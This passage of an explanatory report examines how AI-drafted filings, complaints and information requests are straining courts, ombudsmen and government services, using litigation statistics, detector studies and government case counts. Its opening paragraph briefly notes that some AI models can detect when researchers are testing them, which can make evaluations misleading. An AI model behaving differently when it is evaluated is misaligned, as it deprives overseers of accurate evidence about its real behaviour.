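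Companies control much of the evidence about AI, which is a more pressing problem for assessments of AI itself than fabricated papers. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some models' training data may also have included the answers to a test, and some models can detect when researchers are testing them. A study can therefore mislead even if every number in it is genuine. Better screening software would not help, because the missing results were never in the literature. Panels would need access to the models or to independent test results, such as those from governments' own testing of new models.

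### What faster reports give up

The three bodies give governments quite different roles.

| | Time between full reports | Interim publications | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 6–7 years | Special reports | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve summaries |
| International AI Safety Report | About 1 year | Key Updates | Nominate advisers |
| UN panel on AI | 1 year | Thematic briefs | Appoint members |

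Government approval is slow, but it gives the IPCC's summaries much of their authority. A government that has accepted a sentence about sea-level rise cannot easily dismiss it in later negotiations. The approval process also lets a minority of countries delay the reports, as the current deadlock shows.

The UN panel avoids that risk because no government has to approve its findings, but this also makes the findings easier for governments to ignore. The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The US representative objected to the "nontransparent way" the panel was chosen and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies, the Inquirer reports. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest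 AI clusters, by the panel's figures, so the panel has little standing with the government that could make the most use of its advice.

The panel is also not fully independent of companies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. They bring first-hand knowledge of the most advanced systems, but their employers have an interest in the panel's conclusions.

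Wording that 40 experts can all accept may leave out whatever they dispute. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train it, and that policies which borrow the definition will overlook their responsibility. The preliminary report discusses developers at length elsewhere, so the omission matters mainly if lawmakers copy the definition alone.

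Agreement between the two AI reports is also weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Bengio chairs one panel and co-chairs the other, and the UN report cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points, including the claim that governments must act before the evidence is complete.

Publishing more often would not help panels answer some questions, because the answers depend on years of data about firms, workers and regulations. The UN panel writes, for example, that scientists cannot yet say whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, and that there is little evidence on whether AI governance measures work.

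## Courts: lawsuits written with AI

A court has to deal with every lawsuit that people file, however long or hopeless, whereas a scientific panel can set a cut-off date and ignore everything that appears after it. The best evidence on AI and lawsuits comes from the US federal courts, which receive about 300,000 new civil cases a year, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

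A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff tells the court what happened, which law the defendant broke and what the court should do about it. Filing one in a federal court costs $405, though judges can waive the fee for people who cannot afford it. The defendant then answers the complaint or asks the judge to dismiss it. To avoid dismissal, a federal complaint must allege facts that, if true, would make a plausible claim. People without legal training find complaints hard to write. Those who go to court without a lawyer are called self-represented litigants, or "pro se" litigants in US courts.

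### More plaintiffs without lawyers

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and in 16.94% afterwards. Their filings rose by 55%, from an average of 4,152 cases a quarter to 6,423. Cases filed by lawyers fell by 3%, so the total grew by only 2.9%.

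To test whether this was more than an existing trend, Cohen-Sasson used an interrupted time series. The method fits a line to the period before an event and checks whether the later data depart from it. In its usual form,

share = a + b·t + j·D + k·D·(t − T)

where t is the quarter, T is the quarter of ChatGPT's release, and D is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The first two terms continue the old trend, j is a sudden jump at the release, and k is a change in the slope. Cohen-Sasson found no clear jump (1.09 percentage points, p = 0.17), but the slope steepened by 0.73 points a quarter. By late 2025 the share was about eight points above the old trend.

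The gradual rise fits AI as a cause, because people take up new tools gradually. It also fits anything else that grew over the same three years. A sharp jump in late 2022 would have pointed more specifically to ChatGPT. The share had already reached 13.06% in the last year before ChatGPT's release, above its long-run average.

The share rose most in civil rights cases (from 28% to 36%) and in cases under miscellaneous federal statutes (from 11% to 20%). It hardly changed in intellectual property cases and fell in immigration and Social Security cases.

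### Measuring AI-like drafting

Cohen-Sasson could not observe who had used AI, so he looked for signs of it in 12,842 complaints from people without lawyers, drawn from the two categories with the largest rise. AI-written prose tends to have sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and frequent use of certain words that LLMs favour. Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint from 0 to 1 on each of these features and flagged it if the three ranks added up to more than 2.25, an average above the 75th percentile.

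Some complaints from before ChatGPT also cross that line, so the increase in the flagged share is the useful figure. The share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that plaintiffs wrote in their own format and by 4.3 points among those on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for prose. All three features also began to appear together much more often than chance would explain, as they would if one tool had produced them.

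The following figures compare flagged and unflagged complaints in the plaintiff's own format, all from after ChatGPT's release.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Closed cases that ended in dismissal | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Closed cases that ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
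| Judgments in the plaintiff's favour | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The last row is weak evidence because the flagged cases include only 47 judgments and three wins. The gap in dismissals is better evidence. Cohen-Sasson suggests that LLMs write convincing legal prose but are worse at providing the specific facts that make a claim plausible. People with weaker claims may also be more likely to file now, perhaps because a chatbot agreed with them too readily.

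Timing may explain part of the gap. AI-like drafting became more common over the period, so the flagged cases are newer on average. A newer case that has already closed is more likely to have ended in a quick dismissal.

### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied 4.5 million federal cases going back to 2005 and found almost the same rise, from about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167 a year, while cases where only the defendant lacked a lawyer became slightly less common. The growth reached nearly every state and was concentrated in types of cases where many people already represented themselves.

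They also ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 200 random complaints from each year, including those by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share was 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

Neither study proves or claims to prove that AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to LLMs at the same time, so there is no comparison group of plaintiffs without AI. A detector cannot show what people would have submitted without an LLM, which was also a limitation at *Organization Science*.

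Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. Household debt has grown, and in 2025 the federal government cut back its own enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, leaving people to sue for themselves. Neither fits the data very well. People who fall behind on debts mostly get sued, but the growth is among plaintiffs. The enforcement cutbacks began in 2025, but the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. The cutbacks could still have contributed to the further rise in 2025.

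Visible AI drafting is also too rare to account for the whole increase. Since ChatGPT's release, self-represented cases have averaged 6,423 a quarter, 2,271 above the old level. Those additional cases make up 35% of the current total, but the share of AI-like complaints rose by at most 13.9 percentage points. Less visible uses may explain some of the difference, such as when a chatbot tells someone they have a claim and they fill in the court form themselves. AI probably caused a substantial part of the rise, but nobody has measured how much.

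### Why courts cannot turn cases away

Federal courts cannot turn away cases the way a journal can reject papers, and Americans have had a statutory right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789. Judges must also read complaints from people without lawyers charitably and overlook technical defects where they can.

Each filing creates work for several people. A clerk records it, the other side responds, and a judge reads both documents and rules. A judge dismissed one AI-drafted case for lack of a valid claim, but clerks still had to read, record and publish every page, TechRound reports. Congress sets the number of federal judges and has added few since 1990. According to Shah and Levy, current guidance also forbids judges to draft opinions with AI.

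The new cases are more numerous, and each involves more activity. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the court's record of each motion, response and order. Entries in the first 180 days of a self-represented case rose from an average of 16.9 before ChatGPT to 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025. Because there were also more cases, the total per court rose by 158%. Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases handled by lawyers, so lawyers seem to be writing more too.

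But cases took no longer to finish and ended in much the same ways. Judges dismissed 63% of the self-represented cases that closed within 180 days, compared with 60% before ChatGPT. This is compatible with Cohen-Sasson's finding, because a gap of 7.5 points in about 14% of cases would raise the overall rate by only one point. Either judges and clerks are working harder or they are giving each document less attention, but nobody has measured which.

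Some of the new filings may be easier to handle. Judge Braswell and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). A badly organised handwritten complaint can take longer to understand than a clear one with a weak argument.

### The Stanford study of state courts

State courts handle over 90% of American cases, but their records are harder to study. In November 2026, Stanford researchers published estimates of AI use in four state courts, and Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* summarises them. The researchers first tried existing detectors, which worked poorly on legal text, with its narrow vocabulary and repeated standard phrases. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California.

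The researchers needed legal documents that were certainly AI-written, so they used legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases in which a judge has criticised someone for citing invented cases. LLMs often produce such citations, with realistic names and page numbers. The researchers combined nearly 1,000 filings from the database with controls to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket.

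Their calibration method, ScoreMix, estimates how many new filings resemble the ones with invented citations more than they resemble filings from before ChatGPT. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why calibration helps. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the known AI filings, 5% of the old ones and 30% of this year's. The AI-written share is then

(30 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 33%

A looser setting might flag 95% of the known AI filings and 40% of the old ones. It would flag 58% of this year's filings, but the same calculation would again give an estimate of 33%.

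By this method, AI-like drafting in Santa Clara rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the examined complaints in 2026. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that it rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026 among self-represented plaintiffs, and that about a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI. These estimates could be too low, because people who check their citations may also edit the text until it no longer resembles the benchmark. For the same reason, Pangram may have missed AI use in Shah and Levy's sample. It probably didn't overstate AI use by much, since it wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints.

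The Stanford figures describe how people write complaints, not how many they file. Civil filings in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract cases, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Court administrators don't know whether AI was involved, but it is unlikely to explain much of the rise, since Pangram flagged only 1% of federal complaints in 2023.

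The Stanford estimates also leave out debt collection, as KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) notes. Companies file these cases in bulk, and Campbell Law Observer's *AI’s Threat to Judicial Economy* cites reports that only 4% of the people they sue file an answer. AI could therefore add to the courts' workload by helping these companies, which already have lawyers, file more cases.

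### Germany, Australia, and England and Wales

Germany's social courts decide disputes about entitlements such as unemployment benefits, pensions and health insurance. People can apply for an urgent provisional decision, for example when a benefit office has stopped their payments. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, these urgent applications rose by 55% in 2025, according to *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a press release from the judges' association NRV. The association blames AI for part of the rise.

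The 55% covers only part of the courts' workload. Ordinary claims in the same state rose by 9.3%, to 66,308, and were still a quarter below their 2018 level, according to official figures in Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). New cases rose by almost 20% in Hesse (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026) and by 15.6% at the Berlin social court (Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg, 2026).

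The evidence for AI's role is mostly judges' impressions. The president of the Duisburg court writes in Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) that much suggests AI was largely responsible for the jump in urgent cases, especially in the second half of the year. Yet the court's average case length fell from 14.8 to 13.65 months, and its backlog grew by only 4.4%. Across the state, courts closed 5% fewer ordinary claims than in 2024, and their backlog grew by 4.3%. Urgent applications may have taken judges away from ordinary claims, making people with those claims wait longer.

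Sächsische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit reports that claimants in Saxony's social courts won 21.2% of the cases that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4%. The rate had already fallen from 26.3% in 2022, before the number of cases began to rise, so the latest drop may not mean that weaker claims are arriving.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil courts in England and Wales, warned in a lecture that AI may vastly increase the number of claims because it can create them for free. Tomlinson and Meers, in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, reply that it isn't yet clear whether or where AI is raising demand. They also ask whether it would do so by telling people that their problem is a legal one, showing them which court to use, or writing the documents. The right response depends on the answer, because discouraging people who have just learned about a valid claim is much harder to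 justify than discouraging careless drafting.

Tomlinson and Meers also describe Australia's employment tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, where the numbers are clearer. It received a little over 30,000 cases a year until about 2023, about 40,000 in 2023–24, and around 44,000 in 2024–25, and it expected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26. Its president, Justice Hatcher, considers AI the only reasonable explanation for most of the growth and says the commission's performance has started to decline. But if Australians took up AI drafting no faster than American litigants did, something else probably contributed to the increase in 2023–24.

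### Disclosure rules and fines for invented citations

The Fair Work Commission is adding a question about AI use to its forms. According to ComplexDiscovery, the California Assembly rewrote a bill in 2026 to require disclosure for every document a party submits to a court. Disclosure would help a judge decide which filings to check only if few people used AI, and in Santa Clara nearly three quarters of complaints from self-represented litigants show signs of it.

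Connecticut's judges have chosen a more useful rule, which requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to verify every citation and piece of evidence that AI produces or risk losing the case (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). This makes the people who use AI responsible for checking its output, but the court still has to find out who ignored the rule.

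Fines have not stopped invented citations. Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide by April 2026, about 800 of them in the US, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). A federal court had recently ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700. Prosecutors make these mistakes too. Johnson's *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026) reports that a California appeals court decided in August to appoint a judge to investigate AI errors in four criminal cases.

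US federal courts penalised improper AI use 13 times in 2024 and 147 times by September 2025, Campbell Law Observer reports. Over the same two years, the share of federal complaints that the AI detector Pangram flagged only tripled, so much of the increase in penalties probably reflects judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. Because AI use also grew, penalties could have risen even if fines deter some misuse.

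Fines are a weak deterrent for people without lawyers. A federal judge in Illinois fined one plaintiff $1,500 in March 2026. If one in 100 AI-drafted complaints led to such a fine, the expected cost would be $15, far less than the filing fee. Some litigants are also victims. *Business Is Apparently Selling AI-Hallucination-Filled Documents to Unwary Litigants, Court Says* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes an Arizona foreclosure case in which a judge found that a homeowner had apparently paid people who posed as lawyers and used AI to write baseless claims for her.

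Courts could check citations automatically when a document arrives. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds of error. A database lookup can catch two: a case that does not exist and a case name that does not match its citation. Catching the other three (a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a misrepresented ruling) requires the text of the opinion.

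In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI models could find them. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was only 55%. If both figures describe the same set of flags, about six in ten flags were wrong. Newer models probably do better. Simple lookups can already catch invented cases, but a complaint with perfect citations can still have no merit.

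### Standard forms, filing limits and AI triage

Federal courts publish standard complaint forms, which ask plaintiffs for the facts a court needs to judge whether a claim is plausible. The forms make it harder to bury those facts in pages of legal argument. They may also attract more cases by making filing easier, but AI has already made it easier for the plaintiffs who use it.

Simpler procedures would also help people who don't use AI. A study of about 150,000 eviction filings in Los Angeles found that the court's needlessly complex procedures were a central part of the problem of access to the courts (described in Stanford University, 2026). Nobody has yet shown how much staff time forms save when many plaintiffs use AI.

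Limits on individual filers would probably reduce the workload much less. American courts can order someone with a history of frivolous lawsuits to get permission before filing again. But four in five of the AI-like complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample came from plaintiffs appearing in it for the first time. The NIH's cap on grant applications has the same weakness.

AI triage could give courts more capacity. Texas has a project that uses AI to help sort cases into categories, Michigan News Source reports. Stanford researchers are building a tool for the Los Angeles courts that reviews requests for default judgments in debt cases, where the defendant has not responded, according to Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*. Default judgments are a sensible place to start, because the court has to check the creditor's paperwork even when nobody disputes it.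 Shah and Levy suggest that a new lower court could sort the simplest cases mostly with AI.

None of these projects has published results on time saved or cases wrongly sorted. A triage tool that favored polished filings would make the courts' problem worse, since the AI-like complaints had more citations but were dismissed more often. Errors would also be more serious than at a journal, because an author can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, but a tenant whose urgent application is put in the slow queue may lose their home before a judge reads it. A tool that only moves apparently urgent cases forward, and leaves every dismissal to a judge, would limit that risk.

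### Access to justice and delay for others

Some of the new plaintiffs have gained from suing. In Shah and Levy's data, the number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. A settlement may be worth very little, but it is usually more than the plaintiff would have got without suing. Some of these people had no other source of help. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes a father who approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before he and his son used AI to sue four universities for racial discrimination.

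The poorest plaintiffs have gained too, though apparently less than others. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, and Cohen-Sasson concludes that the surge is not mainly about people in financial hardship. But multiplying those shares by the quarterly totals shows that fee-waiver cases rose by nearly a third, from 1,760 to about 2,300 per quarter.

A defendant such as a small business has to pay a lawyer to answer a hopeless claim, even if the judge dismisses it a few months later. Longer waits for other litigants are a reasonable fear, but the evidence for them is limited so far. Justice Hatcher reports slower cases at the Fair Work Commission, and the backlog of ordinary claims has grown in North Rhine-Westphalia, but American federal cases took no longer in 2025 than before the pandemic.

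## Government services: complaints, claims and information requests

Like courts, many other public bodies must respond to whatever people send them. Councils must answer complaints, benefit offices must decide claims, and most agencies must reply to information requests. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, by Schmitz and colleagues, reports the broadest search so far for services that AI is straining. They define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, so the surge can include complaint letters that people ask ChatGPT to write.

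### How 2,288 services became 84 cases

The search covered 12 countries, from Estonia to Brazil, and 13 kinds of service in each, including benefits, tax, housing and information requests. For each of the 156 combinations, an AI model with web search listed services that might have had a surge. This produced 2,288 candidates. A human reviewer removed 78 of them, AI models researched the rest in up to five rounds, and the reviewer then decided which to keep. A case had to pass three tests:

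1. There is a specific way in which AI could make the service easier to use, for example by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
2. An official statement or another good source indicates that demand has changed in a way that fits this explanation. A rise in the statistics is not enough by itself.
3. A government body or a reputable outside source has publicly linked the change to AI.

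Only 84 candidates (3.7%) passed, and they came from 11 of the 12 countries. The third test excluded the most candidates. An agency that had a surge but never mentioned AI in public would fail that test, so the 96% failure rate doesn't show that most services are coping.

Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases; in the other 26, only outside sources did. In 87% of cases, people used LLMs to write legal-sounding text with little effort and submitted it by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own. Requests became more complex and more numerous in 42 cases, only more complex in 34, and only more numerous in eight. In the German social courts, some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

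Most of the people involved seem to have acted in good faith. The exceptions include Brazilians who applied for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised campaigns that filed information requests or voter registration challenges in bulk.

The dataset contains only positive cases, so it cannot show how common such surges are. It also cannot show that AI caused them. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. But these officials are not fully independent. They read similar news about AI, and an agency with a backlog has a reason to blame a new technology instead of its own performance. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT. The cases are therefore good evidence that officials in many countries are receiving AI-written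 requests, but much weaker evidence of how much demand AI has added.

### Which services are most exposed

The more serious cases, such as objections to property tax valuations in the Netherlands, have two things in common. A successful submission is valuable to the person who makes it, or it forces the office to do work that the law requires. Also, the difficulty of submitting used to hold demand down, rather than any deliberate limit. In the simple model of demand, both V and c were high for these services, so a fall in c gives many people a reason to apply. Schmitz and colleagues expect tax offices and courts to be among the most exposed.

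For a closer assessment, they propose a risk matrix of 13 factors, five on how likely a surge is and eight on how much harm it would do. The UK's Housing Ombudsman, which settles disputes between residents and social landlords, provides a worked example.

1. **AI capability and access (factors 1 and 2).** A housing complaint consists mostly of text, and free chatbots can write it. This raises the risk.
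2. **The way in (factor 3).** The ombudsman launched a new online complaint form in November 2024, so a resident can paste in a chatbot's text. This also raises the risk.
3. **Effort (factor 4).** Residents normally have to take a complaint through their landlord's own process first, which has two stages. Many people presumably used to give up, so there may be a lot of hidden demand.
4. **Benefit (factor 5).** The service is free. It ordered £4.8 million in compensation in 2025-26, or about £550 for each case it decided, and it can also order repairs.
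5. **Spare capacity (factors 6 to 9).** Each case costs the ombudsman about £2,220, four times the average compensation, and it already has a backlog. A surge would therefore do a lot of harm.
6. **Rules and budgets (factors 10 to 13).** The ombudsman can't easily turn away eligible residents. But landlords fund it and also pay the compensation, so a surge doesn't use up a fixed public budget, as it might at a benefits agency.

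The ombudsman is therefore likely to face a surge in complaints and would struggle to process it, though it has a better way to pay for more staff than many agencies. Others could reasonably weigh these factors differently. Schmitz and colleagues have not tested whether the matrix predicts which services get into trouble, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast.

### Complaints to the Housing Ombudsman

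The Housing Ombudsman decided just over 7,000 cases in 2024-25, up from about 2,600 in 2021-22, according to its 2024-25 annual report (Housing Ombudsman, 2026). These figures measure its output, not the demand it faces.

| Year | Complaints and enquiries | Accepted for formal investigation | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-21 | 15,914 | 2,253 | 2,185 |
| 2021-22 | 26,259 | 4,001 | 2,618 |
| 2022-23 | 32,126 | 5,109 | 2,641 |
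| 2023-24 | 40,945 | 8,176 | 5,465 |
| 2024-25 | 44,508 | 11,349 | 7,008 |

Formal cases grew fastest, by 78%, in 2021-22, which ended eight months before ChatGPT's release. The Housing Ombudsman (2023) described that year's volume of work as unprecedented.

The later figures may reflect the use of AI. Formal cases equalled 14–16% of complaints and enquiries in the first three years, 20% in 2023-24 and 25% in 2024-25. More people were pursuing their complaints to the formal stage, as one would expect if a chatbot wrote each letter for them. But the ombudsman's code on how landlords must handle complaints also became legally binding in 2024-25, which could have had the same effect.

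The ombudsman's statements differ on whether AI is increasing complaints. The foreword to the annual report predicts that demand will stay high partly because AI makes it easier to complain. In *Will complaint-handling be one of the first social landlord services exposed*, written while he was the ombudsman, Richard Blakeway describes a sharp rise in referrals one August and says he had heard that residents might be using AI. Yet the Housing Ombudsman's *Business Plan 2026-27* (2026) forecasts a further 60% rise in cases without listing AI among the reasons. It cites past growth, higher standards for landlords and more complaints reaching the second stage of landlords' own procedures. Poor housing is also an obvious cause. The Housing Ombudsman (2025) reported a 474% rise in complaints about repairs and called repairs the biggest single cause of complaints.

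The Housing Ombudsman (2026) upheld 62% of the complaints in 2025-26, down from 71% the year before. Part of the fall comes from a change in method, without which the rate would have fallen from 68% to 65%. The ombudsman also found more often that the landlord had already offered a reasonable remedy. In US federal courts, by contrast, judges dismiss most of the self-represented plaintiffs' cases that close early. A measure that simply discouraged complaints to the ombudsman would mainly turn away people whose landlords had failed them.

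The ombudsman has responded by increasing capacity. It shortened its reports and introduced quicker investigations for low-risk cases, and it expects the cost per case to have fallen by 27% in two years. In April the Housing Ombudsman (2026) announced that it would hire almost 80 more caseworkers and raise the annual fee from £8.03 to £9.64 per home. Landlords pay this fee, so it doesn't deter residents from complaining. But the fee per home is the same however many complaints a landlord generates. Ten landlords account for 30% of open cases but only 23% of homes, and the ombudsman is considering charges that would reward good complaint handling.

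These measures have not yet let the ombudsman decide cases as fast as it accepts them. In 2025-26 it accepted over 13,000 cases and decided 8,783. It plans to more than double its decisions to nearly 20,000 in 2026-27.

Complaints to England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman have recently risen more sharply. Its *News from the Ombudsman* reports 27,625 complaints in 2025-26, up 33% in one year, with increases in every service area. A new housing law could not explain an increase across all services, but either AI or a general decline in council services could.

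### How AI makes complaints harder to answer

AI can increase the work each complaint takes as well as the number of complaints. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, by CMS, a law firm that advises organisations receiving them, describes letters that have grown from one page to several and cite laws that do not exist. Staff have to work out what the person wants, check the citations and write a reasoned reply. The complainant can then produce another long letter in seconds, and staff have to repeat the process. Legal threats in the first letter can also make it harder to settle a small problem informally.

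Rhondda Cynon Taf, a Welsh council, noticed more complaints about its social services that were probably written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). Staff at other UK public bodies report growing workloads without extra budget (TechRadar, *Everyone's got a free lawyer*). Most of this evidence is based on staff observations rather than counts.

CMS suggests that organisations answer the main points instead of every point, and consider structured forms or word limits. A word limit would need exceptions, because a family with five years of disputes over a disabled child's care may have a lot to explain.

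### Consumer complaints in the United States

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit reporting companies. ProPublica reports that the number of complaints in the bureau's public database rose from around 280,000 in 2019 to more than 2.7 million a year about five years later. Almost three years of that period came before ChatGPT's release.

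The growth was also very uneven. More than 2.3 million of the later complaints were about credit reporting. Even if every complaint in 2019 had also been about credit reporting, the subject would account for over four fifths of the increase. A general writing tool should make it easier to complain about anything, so most of the surge probably has a cause specific to credit reports. These reports affect whether people can get a loan, a home or a job, which gives people a strong reason to get bad entries removed.

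Companies that act for consumers could also have contributed. Schmitz and colleagues point out that claims companies were sending templated claims in bulk long before LLMs. LLMs could make such letters cheaper and more varied, but ProPublica's figures do not separate complaints written by individuals from those written by companies or chatbots.

More than half of the credit reporting complaints led to some relief. This suggests that many were valid, though a company may find it cheaper to delete a disputed entry than to investigate it.

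### Freedom-of-information requests

Freedom-of-information laws let people ask public bodies for documents and data, usually without giving a reason. US federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests last year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026). The researcher David Cuillier concluded that AI had written all or part of at least 29% of the requests to the Department of Education in July, compared with almost none before 2025. That is strong evidence that people are writing requests differently, but it comes from one department in one month.

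AI also makes public records more valuable. Start-ups collect records from thousands of agencies and use AI to turn them into sales leads for companies that want government contracts. Two of these start-ups, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send about 180,000 requests a year, and a third, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day. At that rate, NationGraph alone would send more than twice as many requests in a year as all federal agencies receive. Many requests go to small offices. The clerk of Panton, a Vermont town of 660 people, used to get about one request a year from SmartProcure but now gets one every quarter, and other companies write monthly or more often.

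Australia's federal government has considered bringing back fees for information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Opposition parties called the plan undemocratic. A fee adds to c, the cost of submitting, so it deters the people who would pay the least for an answer. If a request costs A$30, a resident who would pay A$20 to learn why the council closed a playground won't ask, but a company that expects to earn A$200 from the same office's purchasing records still will. If companies cause much of the growth, as in the United States, a flat fee could deter residents and leave much of the workload in place. Charging commercial users more would target the growth better, although a company could ask individuals to file on its behalf.

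Existing rules also let British public bodies limit the work by refusing requests that would cost too much to answer, are vexatious or repeat an earlier request. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that lawmakers wrote none of these rules with AI in mind. Under official guidance, whether a request is vexatious depends on its burden, motive and value, not on how someone produced it. This seems right, since a clear question deserves an answer whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

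Publishing the answers to information requests could reduce demand without deterring anyone. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) explains that because requests on its website WhatDoTheyKnow are public, people don't need to ask for a document that someone else has already obtained. This works best for documents that many people want and does little for a request about one street or one contract. When people complain that a public body has mishandled a request, Britain's information regulator also gives priority to cases with a wider public benefit.

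### Benefit claims and appeals

Nine of the 84 cases concern benefits and social protection. In the UK, appeals over benefit decisions have risen, according to a dashboard by Schmitz described in Computer Weekly. Appeals would be more informative as a share of the decisions people could appeal, because a benefits office that refuses more claims will face more appeals even if nobody uses AI.

Benefits differ from complaints and information requests because each successful claim costs the government money every month. If AI helps 10,000 more eligible people claim £100 a week, the bill rises by £52 million a year, and faster processing only means the government starts paying sooner. Many countries also forbid fees for welfare applications. Schmitz and colleagues therefore think some governments may cut payments or restrict who qualifies. That would reduce demand however good AI becomes, but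 existing claimants would lose money because more people had started claiming.

### What governments did

Governments responded explicitly to AI in 47 of the 84 cases, often with little more than guidance on its use. Schmitz and colleagues sorted the more concrete measures into three groups.

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for staff | 21 | Detecting fake medical certificates in Brazil |
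| Added friction | 14 | Stopping Dutch intermediaries from collecting fees on certain requests |
| Small redesigns | 13 | A South Korean service for checking that a case number is genuine |

Nearly all the AI tools handle a single step, such as sorting consultation responses, while people do the rest. The Property Ombudsman, which handles complaints about estate agents in the UK, also uses AI to manage its growing workload. The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman* reports that the ombudsman has ruled out making people declare whether AI wrote their complaint.

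There is little evidence that these responses worked. Schmitz and colleagues write that the responses "appear effective" and give fees for information requests in Australia as an example, but elsewhere they say the government has only considered those fees. They also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the responses succeeded. They base their confidence mainly on earlier surges, in which fees, identity checks and limits reduced demand.

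### Moderate strain and the appeal of fees

Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate. They found overworked staff, requests for larger budgets and calls to change the law, but nothing as serious as some earlier mass-comment campaigns, and they think services are unlikely to collapse. Some British services look more strained. Freedman (2026) reports in *Drowning in slop* that the number of people bringing claims to employment tribunals rose 39% in the year to March, and that tribunals are now scheduling hearings for 2029, which leaves some workers waiting three years. AI's share of that rise is unknown.

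The larger worry in both accounts is how governments will react. An office with a payment system can introduce a fee within weeks, while a new digital service may take years and often needs a change in the law. Once a surge has begun, a fee or a barrier may be the only measure that can take effect in time. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect many governments to choose fees or barriers, even though these deter poorer and less digitally literate people most. Freedman fears that panic could lead governments to impose extreme versions of them.

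Fees would also leave much of the problem unsolved. In 34 of the 84 cases, requests had become more complex but not more numerous, and a fee per request would not make them shorter.

To avoid relying on fees, Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments check now which services are exposed and which responses are legal, and build digital identity into the most exposed services. In some cases a government can remove the application. TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services*, written with Schmitz, suggests paying certain benefits automatically to everyone who qualifies. The government would then have no claim forms to read, but it would need accurate records of people's incomes and households, and a budget that covers everyone entitled to the money.

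## Public consultations and letters to lawmakers

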